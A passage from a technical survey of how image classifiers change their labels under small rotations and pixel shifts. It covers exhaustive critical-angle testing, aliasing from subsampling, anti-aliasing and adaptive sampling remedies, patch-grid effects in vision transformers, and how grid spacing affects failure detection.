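The number of critical angles thus grows with the cube of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Pei and colleagues give a looser upper limit, the square of the number of pixels, which grows 16-fold when the width doubles. Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images*, list the cubic rate for rotations as an established result.

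On a 224-pixel photograph, the average range is 0.00004 degrees wide. From one range to the next, typically four of the 50,176 pixels take their value from a different place. Pictures from neighboring ranges are therefore almost identical, and a classifier will nearly always give them the same label. Thousands of label changes on one photograph may form only a few long runs, since a run one tenth of a degree wide would contain about 2,400 critical values.

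### How often the label changed

Pei and colleagues tested 15 vision systems, including six ImageNet classifiers from 2014 to 2017, on twelve kinds of transformation. They counted violations, which are critical values at which the classifier's first-choice label differs from its first choice for the unchanged photograph. A violation is not quite the same as a failing point, because it doesn't depend on the true label. The six classifiers mislabel 21% to 30% of ordinary test photographs, and on those a violation can be a switch to the correct label.

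The next table gives the average number of violations per photograph, with the approximate share of the maximum number of critical values.

| Classifier | Image width | Rotation within 2° | Shifts within 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 224 | 8,782.8 (9%) | 56.2 (14%) |
| VGG-19 | 224 | 25,307.7 (27%) | 49.7 (12%) |
| MobileNet | 224 | 11,459.3 (12%) | 61 (15%) |
| Xception | 299 | 10,603.8 (5%) | 197 (49%) |
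| Inception-v3 | 299 | 45,642.8 (20%) | 40 (10%) |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 9,757.8 (10%) | 19 (5%) |

If the critical angles are spread fairly evenly, a 10% share means that rotations too small for most people to notice changed the label over about 0.4 of the 4 degrees. Some of the changes were large. MobileNet's first choice for one photograph was "stage", followed by several musical instruments, but after a rotation its first choice was "jellyfish". After a shift, Inception-v3's label for an image changed from "cassette player" to "Polaroid camera".

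I would not rank the six classifiers by these figures, though, because each is an average over only ten photographs and a few difficult ones can dominate it. Inception-v3's average amounts to about 456,000 violations in total, which could all come from two photographs that changed label at nearly every angle and a third with several thousand violations. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are closely related networks with similar accuracy, yet their rotation averages differ by a factor of nearly three. The choice of photographs could easily explain that difference.

 

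Pei and colleagues also tried a looser standard, which accepts the new label if it was among the classifier's top two choices for the unchanged photograph. This sharply reduced the number of violations, while accepting the top three or more choices brought much smaller further reductions. Many of the changes are therefore swaps between the first and second choices, as expected when two labels have nearly equal scores.

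The paper's abstract reports that VeriVis verified "around 31.7%" of the test images, meaning that no allowed transformation changed the label. This figure is the average for MobileNet over median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, and doesn't cover rotation or translation. Each of those four transformations has only three or four critical values, which made it feasible to test all 100,000 images of the ImageNet test set. Pei and colleagues observe that the share of verified images falls as the number of critical values rises, so the share for rotation is probably lower.

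### Where the violating values lie

An exhaustive list of results is ideal for checking whether failures are scattered, because it leaves no untested angle between two tested ones. Pei and colleagues examined how the violating values are distributed and report that a few transformations follow a simple pattern but most "do not display any obvious patterns".

They chose to plot only average smoothing and brightness because each has a single parameter with few values, which makes it easy to plot. Each plot used one photograph and MobileNet. Average smoothing replaces each pixel with the average of a square block around it. Block sizes above 6 always changed the label, so the violations formed one run at the top of the range. For brightness, they saw no obvious pattern among the 200 values.

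There is no such plot for rotation or translation. The general statement about most transformations presumably includes them, but it is based on visual judgement, without a count of runs or isolated violations. The brightness plot is also a poor guide to rotation, because one step of brightness changes nearly every pixel, while one step of rotation typically changes four. A rotation plot at full resolution would therefore probably show much longer runs.

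Pei and colleagues also tested rotation on Dave-orig, a network that steers a car from camera images 100 pixels wide. Dave-orig isn't a classifier, so a violation here means that its steering output moved by more than a fixed tolerance. When they widened the range from 2 to 3 degrees in each direction, the average number of violations rose from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1. The wider range should add about 4,200 critical values to the original 8,370. If both averages cover the same images, about 53% of the added values were violations, compared with 16% of the original ones. The violations therefore become denser at larger angles, which is compatible with both a ragged edge and a clean threshold. The steering output also naturally exceeds a fixed tolerance more often as the picture turns further.

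### The cost of adding shifts

VeriVis took an average of 714.5 seconds to test all rotations of one photograph on VGG-19, and 8.6 seconds to test all shifts. Pei and colleagues ran it on a laptop with a graphics card and classified the pictures in batches, which cut the time per picture from 103.9 to 5.9 milliseconds.

Testing rotations and shifts separately misses failures that need both, which Engstrom and colleagues found to be common on MNIST. To test combinations, VeriVis pairs every critical value of one transformation with every critical value of the other. For a 224-pixel photograph this gives

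95,496 × 400 = 38,198,400 pictures

That is nearly five times the number of classifications in the whole CIFAR-10 grid experiment, which covered 10,000 images. The time follows from the measurements for VGG-19:

| Basis of the estimate | Time for one photograph |
|---|---|
| 5.9 milliseconds per picture, in batches | 2.6 days |
| 400 times the measured 714.5 seconds for rotation | 3.3 days |
| 103.9 milliseconds per picture, without batches | 46 days |

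A 299-pixel photograph has 90 million combinations. At 3.3 days per photograph, testing a thousand photographs would take about nine years. Even a machine that classified 10,000 pictures a second would need more than an hour for each photograph.

Commercial image-recognition services charge per query. At the $0.001 that Pei and colleagues paid, testing the rotations of one photograph would cost about $95, and testing the combinations of rotations and shifts would cost about $38,000. They tested these services only on transformations with few critical values.

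VeriVis tested combinations of smoothing, brightness changes and shifts on MobileNet. The paper concludes that combining transformations creates new violations, because the number of violations for a combination exceeded the product of the numbers for its parts. But the total can exceed that product without any new violations. MobileNet had on average 23.2 violations among 200 brightness values and 61 among 400 shifts, and the product of these is about 1,400. If each brightness value that caused a violation did so under every shift, and each shift that caused one did so at every brightness, about 20,000 of the 80,000 combinations would be violations. The grid results of Engstrom and colleagues are better evidence that combinations matter.

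The 38 million pictures don't cover every combination of rotation and shift, because the calculation allows only whole-pixel shifts. A fractional shift on its own rounds to a whole one, but combined with a rotation it can push some pixels across a midline and leave others where they were. Ngo and colleagues studied this full problem by dividing all combinations of angle and shifts into classes that yield the same picture. The boundaries between classes are curved surfaces in the three-dimensional parameter space, and crossing one typically moves a single pixel.

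Rotating the 3 by 3 image about its centre gives 16 ranges over a full turn, but Ngo and colleagues counted 29,631 classes when they also allowed fractional shifts. An image 4 pixels wide has 357,421 classes, and one 8 pixels wide has about 161 million. The number of classes grows at most with the ninth power of the width, so doubling the width can multiply it by up to 512. Ngo and colleagues describe computing the whole structure for large images as hardly tractable.

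### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee for rotation holds only if the software that rotates the picture rounds positions the way the calculation assumes. Pei and colleagues used OpenCV, a standard image-processing library with several interpolation rules, but they don't specify which rule they selected or how they filled the empty corners. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change gradually with the angle, so testing one angle from each range calculated here no longer covers the whole range, and testing between grid points requires other methods.

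The result also applies to only one photograph at a time. Pei and colleagues distinguish local safety, where no allowed transformation of a given input causes a violation, from global safety, where this holds for every possible input. VeriVis can establish only local safety. A classifier that keeps its label at all 95,496 angles for one photograph of a dog may still change its label when another photograph of the same dog is rotated. The ranges are exact equivalence classes for a single picture, which are much narrower than the classes software testers usually mean.

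All six ImageNet classifiers are old, so their violation counts are weak evidence about current models. The critical angles still apply because they depend on the image's size, not on its content or the classifier. A tester could calculate them once for 224-pixel images and reuse them for any later model that accepts that size.

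## One-pixel shifts: how subsampling makes predictions flip back and forth

VeriVis counted label changes but did not explain them. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, offer an explanation for the simplest case, a one-pixel shift. The figures below come from the version they revised for a journal in 2019.

### Four ways to change a picture by one pixel

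Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet. Three came from the software library Keras (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). Each network classified 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set, before and after a tiny change. The networks accept only pictures of a fixed size, typically 224 pixels wide, while photographs come in many sizes, so there is more than one way to produce a one-pixel change. They used four:

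| Protocol | Picture before | Picture after |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | A random square of the photograph, resized to 224 pixels | The square moves one pixel diagonally |
| Black surround | The photograph, shrunk to 100 pixels on its shorter side, at a random place on a black 224-pixel canvas | The photograph moves one pixel |
| Filled surround | The same, with the canvas filled in from nearby pixels | The photograph moves one pixel |
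| Scale | The same as for the black surround | The photograph grows by one pixel, for instance from 100 to 101 |

People can't see the difference between the two pictures under any of these protocols. The table below gives the share of photographs for which the network's top label changed.

| | Crop | Black surround |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
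| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

Azulay and Weiss summarise their results as a chance of up to 30% that a one-pixel shift changes the prediction. That figure applies to small pictures on a larger canvas, which look unlike most ImageNet photographs. For ordinary crops, the rate was 5% to 14%. As with VeriVis, some of these changes may correct a wrong prediction.

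Azulay and Weiss also measured how far the probability of the original top class moved, to see whether the label changes were only switches between two nearly equal scores. For the Keras ResNet50, it moved by 9.3 percentage points on average with the black surround and 5.8 with crops. These averages include the photographs whose label stayed the same, so some individual jumps must have been large.

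Their plots for InceptionResNetV2 show such jumps. As an object moves sideways, the probability of the correct label follows a jagged curve, with abrupt drops between neighbouring positions. The curve is also jagged when the object grows slightly and when an otter barely changes its posture across the frames of a video.

Each change of label is a boundary between two runs, so the rate of change also gives some information about scatter. Averaged over all photographs, a path of 20 one-pixel steps would cross about 5.8 boundaries at a rate of 29% per step and about 1.2 at 6%. The changes are concentrated in some photographs, so a typical photograph may have none while another has many.

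### Why a shift of one pixel matters and a shift of two may not

A convolution slides a small filter across the picture and computes one number at every position. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, these numbers move one place to the right, unchanged. ResNet50 ends by averaging each filter's output over the whole picture, and an average doesn't depend on where the values are. A network made only of these parts would give the same answer wherever the object was, apart from effects at the borders.

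Most networks also contain subsampling layers, which save a great deal of computation by keeping only every second value in each direction. Engineers also call this a stride of two. In an invented example, a row of eight pixels contains one bright line. A filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours, and the network sets negative results to zero. The subsampling layer then keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values.

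| Shift | Row of pixels | After the filter | Values kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 5 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 10 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 10 0 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 5 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 10 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 10 0 0 0 | 0 0 10 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 10 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

Without subsampling, the sum would be 10 at every shift. With it, a classifier that reports a line when the sum is above 5 is right at shifts of 0 and 2 pixels and wrong at 1 and 3. A real network combines thousands of such sums, so its scores change less sharply, but they can still rise and fall from one shift to the next.

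The example loses the line because the filter's output is a spike one pixel wide, and samples two pixels apart can miss it. Distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart for the detail in a signal is called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, the samples must come at least twice as often as the signal's fastest oscillation. The values between them can then be recovered.

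Azulay and Weiss show that this is also enough to make the pooled output stable. Write r(x) for the filter's output at position x, and xᵢ for the positions the subsampling layer keeps. If the samples are close enough together, every value is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Now add up r(x) over all positions. Each sample r(xᵢ) enters the total with the same overall weight K, the sum of B over all positions, so the total is K times the sum of the samples. The total stays the same when the picture moves, so the sum of the samples must stay the same as well. A filter that responds smoothly over several pixels can meet this condition, while one that fires only at an exact position can't.

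### Shifts that restore the output exactly

When aliasing is present, only certain shifts are sure to leave the output unchanged. With one subsampling layer, a two-pixel shift does, as in the table. With two such layers, a two-pixel shift of the picture becomes a one-place shift at the second layer, which changes the values that layer keeps, so the picture must move four pixels instead. Each further layer doubles this distance. ResNet50 has five subsampling layers, so its total subsampling factor is 32. Apart from border effects, its output is certain to stay the same only when the picture moves by a multiple of 32 pixels in each direction.

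Azulay and Weiss credit this condition to Simoncelli and colleagues, who stated it in 1992 for image filters, and report that Zhang confirmed it for modern networks in 2019. They put the subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, which would leave one shift in 3,600. A factor of 60 looks too high, since five layers that each halve the grid give 32, or one shift in 1,024. The condition also doesn't fully cover VGG16, whose last layers give every position its own weights instead of averaging, so even a shift of 32 pixels can change the label.

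The subsampling factor matters when choosing the step of a test grid. For a network with a factor of 32, shifts of 0, 32 and 64 pixels are the same test apart from the borders, so a classifier that is right on the unshifted picture will be right at all three, even if it is wrong at the shifts in between. Steps that aren't multiples of 32 can also miss alignments. The first two subsampling layers of ResNet50 have a joint factor of 4, so a grid with 12-pixel steps, like that of Engstrom and colleagues on ImageNet, never changes which values those two layers keep unless it also rotates the picture. An odd step avoids the problem, because 32 consecutive shifts on such a grid cover every alignment with a factor of 32.

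### What aliasing leaves unexplained

Subsampling explains why a classifier can be sensitive to shifts but does not predict which photographs will fail. The two ResNet50 networks have the same layers and subsampling factor, yet one changed its label on 14% of crops and the other on 6.1%. The difference must come from their training or from how the software prepares the pictures.

We also can't use subsampling to predict the angle at which a rotated picture will be misclassified. A rotation moves the edges of a picture further than its centre, so some features keep their alignment with the subsampling grid while others lose it. These alignments keep changing as the angle grows, and no small angle restores them all. It is therefore unsurprising that predictions flip back and forth under rotation, but Azulay and Weiss didn't measure rotations. Interpolation blur also changes with the angle,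 so its effect is hard to separate from that of subsampling.

Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the output of individual layers inside the networks. Classifiers trained on early layers changed their label after a one-pixel shift less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This fits the subsampling explanation, since deeper layers come after more subsampling, but they also come after more of the network's other operations, which could contribute to the effect.

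### How photographers frame their pictures

Training could in principle remove the sensitivity. Standard training uses random crops, so a photograph and its one-pixel shift are equally likely to appear, and a network could learn filters smooth enough that subsampling doesn't make its predictions sensitive to small shifts. But Azulay and Weiss argue that a network can reach a low training error more easily by becoming stable only for pictures similar to those in the training set.

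Those pictures strongly favour some views over others. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier category and found that almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. They also ran a statistical test over all the categories and found bias in the position and size of objects. A network trained on such photographs therefore gets few examples of a small terrier in a corner of the image.

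Two experiments support the argument. In one, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the photograph on its canvas. At around 220 pixels, close to the size used in training, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At around 100 pixels, the rate was about 30% for the more modern networks. In the other, they used ordinary crops and measured how closely each photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The label almost never changed for the photographs that resembled their neighbours most, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for those that resembled them least.

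The second result is a correlation, and unusual photographs are probably also harder to classify. A small change to the image is enough to flip a low-confidence prediction. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence did predict how stable the other networks would be, but seemingly less well than similarity to the training photographs did.

### Testing every shift within a few pixels

The one-pixel experiments compare pairs of pictures. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) instead tested VGG16 and ResNet50 on all 120 whole-pixel shifts of up to 5 pixels each way. They moved a 224-pixel window inside a 256-pixel picture, so there were no gaps to fill. In their example, VGG16 correctly labels a photograph of a weighing scale, but labels it a toaster after a shift of 5 pixels along each axis.

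They wanted to know whether classifiers had overfitted to the ImageNet test set, meaning adapted to its particular pictures, so they looked for the worst shift rather than studying how the failures were arranged. For each correctly classified picture, they searched the 120 neighbours for the most confident mistake. To check the method, they applied it to the training pictures, where overfitting is certain. It detected overfitting with 99.9994% confidence when they used the worst shifts, but not when they used randomly chosen ones. They found no sign of overfitting to the test set.

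*Alias-Free ViT* reports results for newer networks under all 169 combinations of horizontal and vertical whole-pixel shifts from −6 to 6. The shifts are circular, so pixels that leave one side of the picture re-enter on the other. XCiT-Small, a vision transformer that begins with convolutional layers, classified 82.0% of unshifted ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 70.9% of pictures correctly at all 169 positions. For a smaller version, XCiT-Nano, the corresponding figures were 70.4% and 50.9%. A single random shift changed the predicted label for 8.6% of pictures with XCiT-Small and 16.3% with XCiT-Nano.

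### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, and Zhang applied this to image classifiers in 2019. Many networks subsample with a layer that takes the maximum over a small window and moves the window two pixels at a time. Zhang's version takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then keeps every second value. Azulay and Weiss report that this made networks trained on CIFAR-10 much more stable, with a smaller improvement on ImageNet.

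In their own tests of Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time for small pictures on a canvas, and up to 20% of the time for untypical crops. They explain the limit with an example in which a row contains a single 1, the blur uses the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and the next layer passes on only values above 5.

| | Original | One pixel to the left |
|---|---|---|
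| Row | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| Values above 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 6 |

The blur makes both sums 8 after subsampling, but the threshold then makes them differ again. (A standard layer would also subtract the 5, leaving 1 instead of 6, but the sums would still differ.) Neural networks need steps like this threshold because without them, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. Blurring therefore reduces the problem but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

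Leaving out subsampling altogether guarantees that shifts won't change a network's predictions. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and no shift changed its predictions. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of the same design with subsampling. The computation is manageable for images 32 pixels wide, but they did not consider it feasible for larger ones.

### Letting the picture choose the sampling grid

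Adaptive polyphase sampling, which Chaman and Dokmanić introduced in 2020, keeps the subsampling but changes how the layer picks its values. A layer can keep every second value in a row in two ways, starting from the first or the second, and in an image it has four options. The layer compares these sets of values and keeps the one with the most energy, usually measured as the sum of squares, according to *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026).

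In the row with the bright line, the layer would keep the odd-numbered values at shifts of 0 and 2 and the even-numbered values at 1 and 3, so the sum would be 10 every time. The same reasoning applies at each later subsampling layer, so the network gives the same answer for every whole-pixel circular shift.

The guarantee does not extend to fractions of a pixel. *Alias-Free ViT* compares adaptive sampling with its own design, which filters out fine detail around each subsampling and threshold step and uses a form of attention that moves with the picture:

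| XCiT-Small | Standard | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unshifted pictures | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Same label after a random whole-pixel shift | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Same label after a random half-pixel shift | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Correct at all 169 whole-pixel shifts | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Correct at all 169 half-pixel steps | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
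| Training time on eight graphics cards | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

The 78.2% for adaptive sampling overstates how well it handles fractional shifts. For a network whose output doesn't change under whole-pixel shifts, the half-pixel grid contains only four distinct cases, because the horizontal and vertical shifts can each be whole or fractional. The other 165 tests repeat those four. The researchers expect lower accuracy at other fractions, such as a third of a pixel. Their alias-free network handles fractional shifts well but took seven times as long to train as the standard one.

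### Shifts of a real camera

Circular shifts are mathematically convenient, but cameras don't produce them. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this kind of shift by moving a 224-pixel window within a 256-pixel picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stays inside the window at every position.

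The networks included DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large models trained on very large collections of pictures, and an alias-free convolutional network that Michaeli and colleagues built in 2023 to withstand circular shifts. The table shows how often shifting a picture changed its predicted label. "Worst" means that at least one of the allowed shifts changed it.

| Label changed | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, up to 9 pixels | Worst, up to 9 pixels |
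|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| Alias-free network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

The alias-free network was the most stable of the four, so its design also helps with real shifts, but its guarantee does not hold for them. Large training sets gave mixed results. DINOv2 was about twice as stable as ResNet50, while OpenCLIP was no more stable than ResNet50. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, the random rate was roughly a quarter of the worst-case rate in all four networks, so a photograph whose label changes somewhere in that range changes label at about a quarter of the shifts on average.

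The abstract of *Lost in Translation* gives a much higher figure of about 40%, but this is the share of pictures for which a one-pixel shift significantly changes the network's internal description, not the label. Shifman and Weiss used this description to find the most similar of 1,300 pictures of the same class, and counted a change whenever the worst one-pixel shift led to a different picture. This test is demanding because two of the 1,300 may be almost equally similar to the original.

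They also made two-dimensional maps at single-pixel steps, which the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues did not include. For each of two photographs, they used DINOv2 to find the most similar picture at each of 32 × 32 window positions. The match alternates between several pictures across the map instead of forming one region for each. The maps show DINOv2's output switching back and forth in both directions, but they don't show labels, and two examples can't establish how common the pattern is.

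Their own remedy requires no retraining. It scores every 140-pixel square in the picture with a fixed formula and gives only the highest-scoring square to the classifier. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same squares are still present, so the highest-scoring one is usually the same, with identical pixels. For a 224-pixel picture, 87 × 87 squares appear in at least one of the shifted versions, and 83 × 83 of those appear in all of them. If the highest-scoring square is equally likely to be anywhere, the choice stays the same for at least (83/87)², or 91%, of pictures. In practice, the remedy reduced the share of pictures for which some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label from 6.6% to 1.2%, but it also reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, the guaranteed share is only 42%, and the label still changed for 10.6% of pictures.

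### Patches as a coarse sampling grid

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, and its probability for the correct label oscillates as the window moves. Shifman and Weiss attribute this to the way such networks divide a picture into separate square patches. The patches are typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, according to *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), and a shift of a few pixels changes which details are split between patches. The network turns each patch into a single list of numbers. This is in effect a convolution that moves one patch width at a time, so it subsamples by a factor of 14 or 16 in one step.

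*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid itself as a source of aliasing and averages the network's predictions over several grid positions. A circular shift of one patch width keeps every pixel in the same place within a patch. *SmoothShift* (2026) makes this point about LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 14-pixel patches, where a 14-pixel shift preserves the alignment and a 3-pixel shift breaks it. Testing only in steps of 14 pixels would therefore miss any failures caused by misalignment. A shift of a full patch width may still change the prediction, because many transformers also encode each patch's position in the picture.

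### Current models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that small shifts still change the answer for a substantial minority of pictures, though most of the measurements use circular shifts of several pixels rather than one. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one sideways shift of 4 to 16 pixels changed the answer of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for 17% of pictures, close to the 19% for GPT-4o. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports 16.8%, with eight shifts per picture. In one set of 27,944 shifted pictures, 694 of this model's answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. A test that compared only average accuracy before and after shifting would have shown almost no effect. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of 2026, whose sensitivity to a one-pixel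 shift remains unknown.

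## Finer grids and certified intervals: whether isolated failures are isolated

Suppose a classifier mislabels a picture rotated by 6 degrees but labels it correctly at 4 and 8 degrees. The failing band around 6 degrees could be almost 4 degrees wide or a thousandth of a degree wide, and a grid with 2-degree steps would give the same results. A finer grid might show several adjacent failures where the first grid showed one. It might also find other narrow bands that the first grid missed.

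### Why a failing point has some width

With bilinear interpolation, a failing point almost always has failing neighbours if the step is small enough. A tiny change of angle moves each sampled position slightly, and the weights of the four surrounding pixels change gradually with the position. When the position crosses into the next square of four pixels, the weights of the pixels it leaves behind have fallen to zero, so the interpolated value doesn't jump. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) note in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that bilinear interpolation is continuous everywhere and smooth inside each square.

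The network then turns pixel values into scores through weighted sums, maxima and thresholds, which are continuous as well. The margin (the correct label's score minus the highest other score) therefore varies continuously with the angle and the shifts. If the margin is −0.5 at 6 degrees, it stays below zero over some range of angles around 6 degrees, and the classifier fails throughout that range. This argument applies only when a wrong label scores strictly higher than the correct one, because at an exact tie the classifier could be right at all the neighbouring angles.

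The row with the bright line, which illustrated subsampling in the previous section, shows what this means in practice. The classifier reported a line when the sum was above 5, so it was right at shifts of 0 and 2 pixels and wrong at 1 and 3. At fractional shifts, bilinear interpolation divides the line's brightness between two pixels, which gives these sums:

| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 | 5/3 | 2 |
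|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

The failure at a shift of 1 pixel lies in a band of failing shifts from 1/3 to 5/3 of a pixel. The pattern repeats every two pixels, so correct and failing bands alternate however fine the grid is. In this example, the classifier causes the scattered failures, and the grid spacing only makes them look like isolated points.

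A tester who moves a crop window across a larger photograph can shift it only by whole pixels, so a failing shift whose neighbours all pass is isolated. Rotation with nearest-pixel rounding produces a finite list of pictures, which VeriVis can test one by one, but each picture covers a range of angles. Balunović and colleagues point out that no such list is possible in their setting, because the set of transformed pictures is uncountable.

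Rounding pixel values in software can weaken the continuity argument. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) distinguishes pictures with continuous pixel values from those stored in a fixed number of bits. If the software rounds the rotated picture to 256 brightness levels, the picture changes in small jumps as the angle changes and stays constant between them. A failing angle therefore still lies within an interval of failing angles, unless it falls exactly on a jump.

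How the software handles the border also matters. Some software blends the outermost pixels gradually into black. If software instead returns black for every position even slightly outside the picture, a shift of a thousandth of a pixel turns a whole edge column black, so the unshifted picture is itself an isolated point.

If the margin is continuous, failing angles also can't be scattered like the rational numbers, because each one lies in a small interval of failing angles. There is a rational number between any two numbers, yet the rationals have zero total length, so a random draw would practically never hit one. Dai and Gifford recall that the researchers who discovered how tiny pixel changes fool neural networks wondered whether the fooling images resemble the rationals.

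For networks built only from weighted sums, maxima and thresholds at zero, the margin as a function of angle consists of finitely many smooth pieces. The failing angles therefore form finitely many bands, and a grid with a small enough step will sample every band, but this argument provides no way to calculate that step.

### The chance that a grid hits a narrow band

A regular grid with step s and a random offset hits a band of width w with probability w/s, provided the band is no wider than the step. A 2-degree grid has a 5% chance of hitting a band 0.1 degrees wide, and a half-degree grid has a 20% chance.

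The expected number of failing grid points depends only on the total width of the bands. Twenty bands of 0.1 degrees produce one failing point on average on a 2-degree grid, the same as one band of 2 degrees. But the chance of finding any failure at all also depends on where the bands lie:

| Failing angles, 2 degrees in total | Chance that a 2-degree grid hits at least one |
|---|---|
| One band of 2 degrees | 100% |
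| Twenty bands of 0.1 degrees at independent random positions | 64% |
| Twenty bands of 0.1 degrees, spaced exactly 2 degrees apart | 5% |

In the last row, the grid hits either every band or none of them. The same problem arises when a shift grid's step matches a network's subsampling factor.

By the same formula, if all the bands were 0.1 degrees wide, each isolated failing point on a 2-degree grid would represent about 20 bands, all but one of them missed. If the widths vary, the grid is more likely to hit wide bands than narrow ones, so the failures it detects are not a representative sample of all the bands.

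A grid is much less likely to sample a small region when it covers shifts as well as rotations. With the CIFAR-10 grid of Engstrom and colleagues, which has steps of 2 degrees and 1.5 pixels, a box-shaped region of half a degree by half a pixel by half a pixel contains a grid point with probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 2.8%. These figures assume a randomly offset grid, but real grids usually include the upright, unshifted image, where the classifier is most likely to be right.

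### From 775 points to 7,500

One way to check for missed failures is to repeat the test with a finer grid. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml did this in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. Both grids cover rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels, with black fill. The coarse grid has the usual 31 angles and 5 shift values along each axis. The fine grid has 75 angles and 10 shift values along each axis, for 7,500 points in total. If its values are evenly spaced from end to end, its steps are about 0.8 degrees and 0.67 pixels.

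The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives grid accuracy on the coarse grid and then on the fine one. All the networks had worst-of-10 training. The last row adds a stability penalty, which increases the training loss when a network's output for the transformed picture differs from its output for the original.

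| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and transformed pictures | 88.83% → 88.02% | 68.14% → 65.69% | 35.93% → 33.62% |
| Transformed pictures only | 89.75% → 89.29% | 70.35% → 68.28% | 38.21% → 36.04% |
| Original and transformed pictures, with stability penalty | 92.17% → 91.79% | 75.89% → 74.58% | 49.30% → 47.95% |

A finer grid with nearly ten times as many points lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml considered this drop small enough to use the coarse grid in their other experiments. The comparison is informative because the two grids share few points. If both are evenly spaced, they have only three angles and the outermost shifts in common, and the fine grid omits the unshifted picture, so it is close to an independent test.

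The result limits how many pictures can have a single small failing region and no other failures. The box in the previous example measures half a degree by half a pixel by half a pixel. The coarse grid hits such a box 2.8% of the time, and the fine grid hits it about 35% of the time. If such boxes caused the whole 2.45-point drop in the first CIFAR-10 result, about 8% of the pictures would have one.

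Both grids would miss much smaller regions. Even the fine grid has only a 0.3% chance of hitting a box of 0.1 degrees by 0.1 pixels by 0.1 pixels. If every picture that passed the coarse grid contained such a box, accuracy would still drop by less than 0.2 points.

A small drop in accuracy also gives little information about the pictures that had already failed. Grid accuracy counts a picture as failed at its first failing point, so further failures don't change the accuracy. A picture with one failing point on the coarse grid might have one long run of failing points on the fine grid or thirty separate runs, and the accuracy would be the same. The comparison therefore supports using the coarse grid to count pictures that fail somewhere, but it doesn't show at which rotations and translations each picture fails.

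The experiment didn't include ordinarily trained networks either. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues classified only 2.80% of pictures correctly at all 775 grid points, so a finer grid could hardly lower that figure. Counting the failing runs per picture would be a better test of such a network.

### Maps of failing angles

For each training method, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml also plotted which angles between −30 and 30 degrees caused misclassifications for 100 random CIFAR-10 pictures, with one row per picture. Networks trained on a mixture of original and transformed pictures had "more fragmented" failures than networks trained on transformed pictures alone. Adding the stability penalty to the mixed training reduced the fragmentation.

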